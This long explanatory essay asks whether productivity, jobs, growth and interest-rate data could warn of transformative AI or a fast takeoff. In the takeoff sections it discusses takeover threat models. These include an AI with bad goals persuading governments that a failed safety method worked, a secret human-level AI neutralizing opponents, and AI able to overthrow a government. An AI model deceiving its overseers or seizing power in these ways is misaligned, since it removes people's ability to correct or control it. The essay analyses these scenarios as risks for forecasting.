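### Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker

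An economy in which machines replace labor would show other signs besides faster growth. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching "economic singularity", a point beyond which improvements in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* uses three of the six tests and adds its own indicators.

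| Nordhaus's test | Why it matters | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily substitute capital for labor | Cheaper machines would take over more of production | Not tracked; hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Output would no longer depend on scarce labor | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | More income would go to the owners of machines | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Investment would run ahead of production | Not tracked; could go either way |
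| Information technology's share of capital rises | Computers would do more of the work | Mild to strong evidence |
| Uncounted productivity growth rises | Official accounts could miss the gains | Not tracked; no regular data |

The tracker has 12 indicators. On July 1, 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild evidence, six as neutral and none as contradictory. The strong evidence came from capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. The mild evidence came from real interest rates, electricity generation, computing equipment's share of all equipment, and software's share of software and research combined.

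To rate an indicator, the researchers fit a straight trend line to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, along with a model of how it fluctuates around the line. They then simulate thousands of paths for the years after 2019 and compare the average of the latest year's data with the simulations. An average above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one above 80 percent as mild evidence, one in the bottom 20 percent as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

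The simulated paths center on the trend's 2010 level. Suppose an indicator was rising by half a point a year before 2010, stood at 40 percent that year, and kept rising at the same rate to reach 48 percent by 2026. If the simulated values typically vary by 3 points around 40, anything above about 45 percent counts as strong evidence, so the indicator passes easily even though its trend has not changed. The researchers chose this rule because they regard a persistent trend toward capital as evidence in itself.

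If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, about 2.4 of the 12 would rate as mild or strong by chance. Six did, but several of the indicators measure the same boom in computing investment, and others were already on a long upward trend, so the result is much less striking than it looks. Computing equipment's share of all equipment has only recently returned to its level of the early 2000s, when the economy did not transform.

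Perhaps the most informative indicator, though one of the least familiar, is capital's share of customer spending on electronics. The tracker follows each dollar down the supply chain and adds up how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. Suppose a $100 device contains $50 worth of parts, and its manufacturer pays $30 in wages and keeps $20 as a return to capital. If the parts maker pays $20 in wages and keeps $30 as a return to capital, capital receives $50 of the $100, or 50 percent.

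At a share of 100 percent, machines could make more machines without any human labor, and growth could explode. In electronics, the share has been flat or falling slightly. An investment boom alone would not push the share toward 100 percent, so its failure to rise counts for more than the mild ratings for computing equipment and software.

### What Federal Reserve officials expect

The Federal Reserve must interpret the same figures to set interest rates. Faster productivity growth lets the economy expand with less inflation, but if officials count on faster growth that doesn't happen, they may let inflation take hold. Musalem says this happened in the 1970s, when policymakers overestimated how fast productivity was growing.

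Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in a November 13, 2026 speech that AI could raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually" (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026). Six days later, he told a conference that data center construction was already pushing up demand and prices (Schneider, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, 2026). He said productivity gains might later bring prices down, but he gave no date.

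Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh put more weight on AI's potential to aid invention. On November 16, he said that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026). He also warned of widespread job losses, and of a steep fall in share prices if AI investments don't pay off, but he didn't mention inflation.

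Their expectations are compatible, since faster invention could take years to raise output. But Warsh's possibility is more radical, because a faster flow of new ideas could raise productivity growth for as long as the flow continued, while a cheaper way of doing existing work, as in Acemoglu's calculation, raises the level of productivity once.

The difference in timing matters more for interest rates. Schneider reported that markets expected the Fed to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, from a range of 3.75 to 4.00 percent, at its December 8–9 meeting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is due to publish its revised estimate of third-quarter productivity on the morning the meeting begins.

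## How far a reading should change a belief about transformative AI

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a signpost is by dividing the probability of a reading if transformative AI is near by its probability if it is not. Suppose someone gives normal productivity growth next year a 0.85 chance if transformative AI is near and a 0.97 chance if it is not. A normal year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.97, or about 0.88. A ratio below 1 is evidence against transformative AI being near, a ratio above 1 is evidence for it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

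### Bayes' rule in odds form

In August 2026, five people including the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll bet on whether inflation-adjusted US GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the side that expects fast growth staked $60,000 against $240,000. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so these odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a probability of 20 percent. The bet appeals to the side that expects fast growth because it thinks the probability is higher than that, and to the other side because it thinks the probability is lower.

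Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a reading:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The probabilities in the next two examples are illustrations, not estimates. If a person gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, the odds are 0.25. A year of normal productivity growth, with a likelihood ratio of 0.88, lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22, which is a probability of about 18 percent.

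Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that transformative AI is near, and productivity then grows by more than 5 percent two years in a row. They think this growth had a 15 percent chance of happening if transformative AI is near and a 0.5 percent chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 30, so their odds rise from 0.25 to 7.5, and their probability rises to about 88 percent.

The result here depends mostly on the 0.005. That chance has to be small, because even GDP, which also grows when more people work, grew by only 4.7 percent in the best year of the 1990s boom, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). But nobody can estimate the chance of such a rare event precisely. If it were 0.02, the same two years would raise the probability to 65 percent. The first example is much less sensitive, since replacing 0.97 with 0.90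 changes the answer only from 18 to 19 percent.

A normal year can't change this person's mind much because she expected one either way. On her numbers, a normal year has about a 95 percent chance of happening and would lower her probability by 2 points. In the other 5 percent of cases, her probability would rise by 36 points, to 56 percent. The likely small fall and the unlikely large rise must cancel out on average, because if she expected to be more doubtful next year, she should already be more doubtful today.

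### The young-worker gap

Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent behind that of their less exposed peers. We would expect such a gap in the early stages of transformative AI, but also from ordinary automation, in which AI takes over some office tasks and then has no larger effect for decades. Interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have caused some of the gap. The next table applies Bayes' rule to three possibilities, again with invented probabilities.

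| Possibility | Before seeing the gap | Chance of such a gap | After seeing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI within five years | 20% | 0.7 | 26% |
| Ordinary automation only | 50% | 0.6 | 57% |
| Little effect of AI on jobs | 30% | 0.3 | 17% |

The gap is decent evidence that AI is affecting jobs, but most of the resulting increase in probability goes to ordinary automation rather than transformative AI. Someone already sure that AI is affecting jobs would learn very little from it. If she started at 20 percent for transformative AI and 80 percent for ordinary automation, the gap would raise her probability of transformative AI to less than 23 percent.

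A gap among workers in their late thirties would distinguish the two much better. If its chances of appearing in the next two years were 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02, seeing it would raise the 20 percent in the table to about 66 percent.

A reader can also easily count the same evidence twice. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the readings are independent once we know whether transformative AI is near. Payroll records, résumés and job postings partly measure the same fall in junior hiring. In the table, the gap has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 for transformative AI against the other two possibilities combined. Applying that ratio once for each of the three data sources would raise the probability from 20 to more than 40 percent, even though the first source already contained most of the information in the other two.

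### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

The likelihood ratio of a growth figure depends on how much AI would raise growth, and economists expect a surprisingly small effect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

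Respondents gave forecasts for three scenarios, which describe what AI can do by the end of 2030 but not how widely people use it:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can work in any home or factory.

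Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The slow scenario already looks outdated, at least for software, because AI systems were finishing many day-long programming tasks by late 2026.

The next table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
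| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even with AI that outdoes people at most work, the median economist expects long-run growth of only about 3.5 percent. The last ten-year period in which the United States grew faster than that was 1992 to 2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In their written explanations, economists mention slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars.

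If they are right, GDP growth is a poor way to tell which scenario has come true. Karger and colleagues calculated that differences between the scenarios, with slow and moderate combined, account for only 5.1 percent of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2030. Nearly all the rest is uncertainty or disagreement about growth within a scenario.

The economists' pooled answers also allow a rough calculation of likelihood ratios. Their forecasts for growth over the five years center on about 3.4 percent if progress is rapid, with a standard deviation of 1.98 points, and on about 2.4 percent otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1.36. If both follow a bell curve, average growth of 2.5 percent would lower the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 9 percent, and growth of 5 percent would raise it to 33 percent. Growth of 3.5 percent, though close to what economists expect from rapid progress,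 would leave the probability almost unchanged at 13 percent. This is because rapid progress makes a wider range of outcomes possible, so any one ordinary figure becomes less likely.

Other statistics vary in how well they separate the scenarios. These are economists' median forecasts for 2030:

| Statistic | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth per year | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
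| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment rate, ages 20–24 | 9.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Labor's share of output | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

Youth unemployment is 2 percentage points higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the slow one, a difference that an ordinary recession could easily produce. The share of work hours in which people use AI is three times as high in the rapid scenario. Surveys of AI use may therefore be better evidence of which scenario is under way than the economic statistics are, though heavy use could still have modest effects.

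Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited to take the survey completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the well-known category, which included Nobel Prize winners. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward past values. Its scenarios also combine office work with robotics, so two people who both imagined rapid progress may have had different kinds of AI in mind.

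Some people in the AI industry expect far more growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which raises the possibility of 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas agree that AI's abilities will keep growing very fast, but they consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They think double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, including research. It would also require people to keep spending heavily on automated goods instead of on things that still need human labor or scarce materials, firms to keep investing, and AI-driven cyberattacks to do little damage.

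Because of this disagreement, how strongly normal growth counts against transformative AI depends on the definition. If transformative AI means growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, normal growth is direct evidence that it hasn't arrived. If it means AI that could do most people's jobs, as in one of Karnofsky's definitions, normal growth is only weak evidence against it, because most of these economists think such AI could exist while the economy grows by 3 or 4 percent a year.

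### Do normal statistics count against short timelines?

Infante caricatures a common online argument as asking why the economy hasn't been transformed, given that language models have been out for a couple of years. A more careful version has three premises:

1. The economic statistics are still normal.
2. If transformative AI were only a few years away, today's AI would already have changed the economy a lot.
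3. The statistics would show such a change by now.

If all three are true, transformative AI is probably not close.

The statistics are mostly normal. US productivity growth and unemployment are close to their usual levels, and the main exceptions, the young-worker gap and labor's record-low share of income, have possible explanations other than AI.

It is much less clear that today's AI should already have changed the economy. Korinek and colleagues, in a paper published by Anthropic's research institute, model three paths to 2030. Annual GDP growth reaches 2.4 percent on the modest path, 5.4 percent on the substantial one and 15.4 percent on the extreme one. All three start from the same readings in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. On this model, the normal statistics of 2026 have a likelihood ratio of about 1, because they fit all three paths equally well.

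That result comes partly from the model's design, because the researchers started every path at the same point. But the starting point is plausible. They estimate that AI can do about 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. If AI raises productivity on these tasks by 35 percent, the total gain is about half a percent spread over several years, which is too small for national statistics to detect reliably. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who reviewed the model thought that even the modest path understates what is already visible in the data, while others thought the extreme path was better read as a thought experiment.

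The premise that the statistics would show a change by now is also doubtful, because today's figures mostly reflect AI from a year or more ago.

By Bayes' rule, a reading needs a likelihood ratio of about 0.21 to lower a 20 percent probability to 5 percent. Normal statistics have a ratio that low only if the chance of seeing them with transformative AI five years away is at most 21 percent. Anyone who thinks normal statistics nearly rule out short timelines therefore has to believe that, if transformative AI were coming by 2031, the statistics would have had roughly a four-in-five chance of being abnormal by the end of 2026, which is hard to defend given the evidence on adoption.

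The argument will become stronger if adoption spreads and the statistics stay normal. On the substantial path, people use AI for 12 percent of all tasks by 2030, more than eight times the current estimate. If use reached that level and productivity still grew by 2 percent a year, slow adoption would no longer be a good explanation. Most likely, either AI would be saving much less on each task than the model assumes, or the tasks it can't do would be limiting the gains from the tasks it can.

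Time also matters, especially for forecasts with a deadline. For example, someone might give the 15 percent growth in the MacAskill–Moll bet a 20 percent chance by the end of 2033, and expect it most likely late in that period.

| Year | Chance that growth first reaches 15% that year | Chance remaining if it hasn't by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 20% |
| 2028 | 1% | 19% |
| 2029 | 2% | 18% |
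| 2030 | 3% | 15% |
| 2031 | 4% | 11% |
| 2032 | 5% | 6% |
| 2033 | 5% | 0% |

Ordinary growth in the first three years barely lowers her probability, but ordinary growth in the next three cuts the remaining chance by two thirds. If she also expected growth to reach 5 or 10 percent before it reached 15, ordinary growth in 2030 would lower her probability even further.

The argument also gains force when predictions fail. Infante, who expects AI to transform the economy eventually, acknowledges that many early predictions of immediate transformation and mass unemployment have not come true. These failures should mainly reduce confidence in the theories behind those predictions. Suppose a person puts the probability of transformative AI at 20 percent. Half of that comes from a theory that implied only a 0.2 chance of normal statistics in 2026, and half from one that implied a 0.95 chance because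 no effects would be visible before 2028. If the chance without transformative AI was 0.97, normal statistics lower the first theory's share from 10 to about 2 percent and raise the second's from 10 to about 11 percent. The person's total falls to about 13 percent.

If supporters of the second theory move its date to 2030 when 2028 turns out to be normal, and then to 2032, the theory no longer predicts anything. Writing down the probabilities before the figures come out prevents this. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, which sets a deadline of 2030. The bet is more specific. It names the exact GDP series and measures growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession can't count as an AI boom.

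## Whether lagging statistics can warn of a fast takeoff

Growth figures are useful as a warning only if they arrive while people can still act on them. Whether they do depends largely on the length of takeoff, the passage from AI with limited economic effect to AI far beyond human ability. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries and fast if it takes minutes to days.

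In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead defined takeoff by economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the usual 3 percent or so, which means even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest growth in history.

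### Why a slow takeoff would show up in the figures

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Someone would therefore probably build slightly worse AI first, and that AI would already transform the economy. He expects AI that raises growth to, say, 50 percent to come years before AI that doubles output in a year. GDP statistics would then show growth far above its normal range before the most powerful systems arrived.

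The warning might still be short. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and AI output triples every year. In the table below, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
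| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would more than make up the shortfall from a full doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. But the first clearly abnormal year is year 2, which ends only two years before the one-year doubling begins. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced just an eighth as much as people. Only one abnormal year would come before it, with growth of about 11 percent, and the takeoff would count as fast.

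Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it obvious that no four-year doubling of economic output will precede a fast takeoff. He accepts that slightly weaker AI will come before extremely powerful AI, but doubts that it will come years before. Similarly, the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. A chart of its power output would have been useless as a warning. The physicists knew they were close because they counted neutrons as they added each layer, which suggests watching AI research itself instead of its economic results.

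In a later debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave about a 30 percent chance that world output would double within one year without first doubling over a four-year period. So even a proponent of slow takeoff saw a substantial chance that growth figures would provide little warning.

### The point of no return could come first

In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that the date when growth speeds up is the wrong date to watch. The important one is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. The argument goes roughly as follows:

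1. If world growth speeds up in the next couple of decades, advances in AI will almost certainly be the cause. Other candidates, such as fusion power or space mining, are unlikely to manage it that soon.
2. A point of no return brought about by AI would also be an effect of advances in AI.
3. The abilities needed for one may differ from those needed for the other, and so may the delay before each ability has its effect.
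4. Either event could therefore come first, possibly by years.

Suppose AI good enough to speed up world growth appears in January 2028 but takes three years to spread, so growth speeds up in January 2031. Suppose also that AI good enough to cause a point of no return appears in January 2029 and takes only six months to cause it. The point of no return then comes in July 2029, 18 months before growth speeds up, even though the AI that speeds up growth appeared first.

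Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect this order. To replace workers across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a single system advising a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. Taking power can also be faster than bringing new products to market, which requires testing and factories. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. If its developers' safety method had failed, an AI system with bad goals might only need to help persuade governments that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid, rather than seize power itself. Rival superpowers could also keep their best AI off the market, so that it hardly affected growth.

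A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition and still give no warning. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy, but clever enough to neutralize its opponents. World output later doubles in four years before it first doubles in one, but by then the point of no return has passed.

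It is hard to dispute that the point of no return could come either before or after growth speeds up, and Kokotajlo stresses that it might come years after. The stronger claim, that it will probably come before, rests on a list of scenarios. A long list makes it more likely that at least one of them happens, but someone could also list scenarios in which growth speeds up first.

Christiano still expected growth to speed up first. He replied that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms can put a system to use in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. He is right that releases can be fast, since a new model can reach customers on the day its developer announces it. His argument is less convincing about how quickly firms will reorganize to use AI, because they have been slow to do so thus far.

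### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output appeared to be on the same trend as it had been since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. For many of the conquered peoples, the point of no return had come long before anything unusual happened to world growth.

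One critic, commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected that growth of 0.14 percent a year was already high for the time, so an observer with good data might have noticed a change. The reply was that the critic's figures were for population, not output, and that 1700 was chosen because growth first looked unusual then, by which time the outcome was largely settled.

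At 0.14 percent a year, output takes about 500 years to double, so even a perfect statistical agency would have needed generations of data to be sure of a change. That supports the view that growth statistics give poor warning. But conquest by people with ships and guns is a loose analogy for losing control of AI, as Kokotajlo concedes, and there are probably other historical cases that point the other way. The example shows that power can shift long before growth does, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

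### One year or ten

How much warning the statistics give depends on how long takeoff lasts. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level AI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly.

A report by Davidson for Open Philanthropy estimates the length of takeoff from how fast AI's inputs grow. Takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could do all of them. The model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms:

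length of takeoff = effective compute still needed / yearly growth in effective compute

In the central case, doing all the tasks takes about 3,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20 percent of them (3.5 powers of ten), and effective compute grows about twentyfold a year (1.3 powers of ten). Dividing 3.5 by 1.3 gives about 2.7 years to go from 20 percent of the tasks to all of them, which Davidson rounds to three. Aggressive assumptions give six months, and conservative ones give 16 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* adds that significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, and compares the process to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but still deadly.

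Davidson's 20 percent refers to what AI could do, so the statistics reach that point later. Suppose takeoff begins in January 2028 and the figures trail AI's abilities by two years, slightly less than the shortest delay in the earlier bookkeeping example. If takeoff lasts one year, it ends in January 2029, when the latest figures still reflect the AI of January 2027, a year before takeoff began. If it lasts ten years, its first effects appear in the figures in January 2030, eight years before it ends.

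The first effects will also be too small to notice. Suppose economists recognize the change only when the figures reflect AI that is a quarter of the way through takeoff. Then:

warning time = ¾ × length of takeoff − lag

The next table also includes an eight-month lag, the length of the shortest path when AI helped firms adopt it and reorganize around it.

| Length of takeoff | Warning with a two-year lag | Warning with an eight-month lag |
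|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19.5 months too late | 3.5 months too late |
| 1 year | 15 months too late | 1 month |
| 3 years | 3 months | 19 months |
| 10 years | 5.5 years | Almost 7 years |
| 16 years | 10 years | More than 11 years |

These warning times are measured to the end of takeoff, so they would be shorter if a point of no return came partway through. With a two-year lag, any takeoff shorter than two years and eight months ends before economists recognize it. Until then, the statistics would look much the same as if no takeoff were coming, so normal figures would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provide almost no reassurance.

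### Faster research that the statistics can't see

Takeoff could be short if AI speeds up AI research. The best evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

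*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

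The size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

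If the factor of two is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

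research progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same computers, doubling the pace of research progress takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now helps research as much as if Anthropic's staff could do ten days of work each day. Staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Both figures are much less certain than METR's.

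National statistics would barely register even a tenfold speedup. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 10,000 researchers. They would make up about 0.006 percent of a labor force of 170.7 million, and the monthly household survey would include about three of them. If AI took over all their work and none found another job, the unemployment rate, rounded to one decimal place, would not change.

Productivity figures would not reveal a fast takeoff either, because statisticians value the research a firm does for its own use mainly by what it costs. If 10,000 researchers each earn $1 million a year, their work counts as $10 billion of output, whether they discover one better algorithm or ten. Even if statisticians valued ten times as much research at the old price, output would rise by $90 billion, or about 0.3 percent of US GDP, which is well within the usual variation from year to year.

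People outside the companies could miss the speedup too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the publicly released models are consistent with a single jump in progress and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

### A silent intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "silent" version, in which AI has only modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off the loop. Institutions then face extremely advanced AI with little earlier experience to draw on. In the paper's "turbocharged economy" scenario, AI drives growth in many industries, makes many workers redundant and speeds up research of all kinds before the intelligence explosion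 begins. Labor and productivity statistics would give good warning of the explosion in a turbocharged economy, but would be useless for predicting a silent one.

Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous but doubts it is the right one to focus on. Today's AI already seems nearly able to transform parts of the economy, and technologies rarely advance in large jumps. People can also adopt a product suddenly once it is good enough.

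The events of 2026 fit neither path neatly. More than 40 percent of employed Americans use AI at work, so its arrival has hardly been silent. But research at one leading company has sped up a great deal while national productivity growth has stayed ordinary, which is the order of events on the silent path. This would become an explosion only if the faster research led to still faster research.

Researchers disagree about how likely that step is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that better software alone will set off a large explosion within three years. Erdil thinks a fixed stock of computers and data will probably hold progress back. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Mowshowitz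 reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check it.

Christiano's view has become much more urgent. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), another of Patel's interviews, he gives a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If that happened and world output then doubled within another year, takeoff would be fast by his 2018 definition, because at ordinary rates output grows only about 12 percent in four years, far short of doubling.

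### Interest rates as an earlier signal

Financial markets might give more warning than jobs or productivity data. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. People would save less, and lenders would demand higher rates, whether they expected AI to bring explosive growth or human extinction. In a standard model:

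real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With γ at 1, impatience at 1 percent, no extinction risk and growth at 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If everyone were sure of 30 percent growth, the real rate would be 31 percent.

Investors are not sure that explosive growth or extinction is coming, so the effect on bond yields would be smaller than if they were. In either case, a bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to its owner. If investors assign probability p to such an outcome before the bond matures in T years, the bond loses roughly a fraction p of its value, and its annual yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/T.

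| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year real yield | Rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 33% | 4.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If most investors shared Christiano's one-in-three estimate and expected explosive growth or extinction to follow, 10-year real yields would be about 4 percentage points higher than otherwise, which would be hard to miss. If they instead saw a 10 percent chance over 30 years, the effect on yields would be easy to confuse with that of government borrowing or spending on data centers.

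Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the overlapping periods are not independent. Surveys of inflation expectations in 89 countries gave similar results. The researchers focus on long-term rates because the relationship can reverse in the short run, when high rates slow the economy.

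Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction lowers share prices further.

In the original online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. This ambiguity is the main weakness of interest rates as a signal. They reflect what investors believe, and investors can't price in a research speedup that companies keep secret. In July 2026, four months before METR's report, the Stanford tracker rated real interest rates as only mild evidence of transformation.

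Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory because different kinds of economic growth can affect interest rates differently. Growth that gives people more of what they already buy makes an extra dollar less valuable. But if AI led to a treatment that added 20 healthy years of life, people might save more now to afford it, which would push interest rates down.

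Other critics doubt that people who fear extinction would spend their savings. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction will still need money if it doesn't happen. The model allows for this, since that risk leaves half of the reason to save, but real people may plan only for survival and save as much as before.

Expectations of AI might also raise interest rates by making households compete for wealth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and each household's share of the AI depends on its wealth when AI arrives. In the model, competition for those shares raises rates substantially before AI arrives, even under moderate assumptions. A rise in rates could therefore reflect this competition as well as expected growth, which makes it harder to infer from rates when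 AI will arrive.

### When jobs and productivity data would still help

Labor and productivity data could still warn of a takeoff that lasted several years. They would be most useful if AI companies sold their best systems widely as they developed them, because other employers would then adjust their hiring during the takeoff. If companies kept those systems for their own research, or governments kept them secret, the data would mostly reflect the effects of older, weaker AI.

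For these statistics to give warning, the AI abilities that change jobs would also have to arrive well before those that could bring about a point of no return. This is more plausible if dangerous AI needs robots, factories and many cheap copies, which would also affect the economy, than if persuasion or hacking is enough.

Publishing the data faster would help only a little, because most of the lag comes from the time firms need to adopt AI and reorganize.

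Governments would also need time to respond. If passing and enforcing a law took a year, the statistics would have to show a three-year takeoff at least a year before it ended. In the example above, the lag could then be at most 15 months, but it is 26 months on the shortest path for bookkeeping without AI's help.
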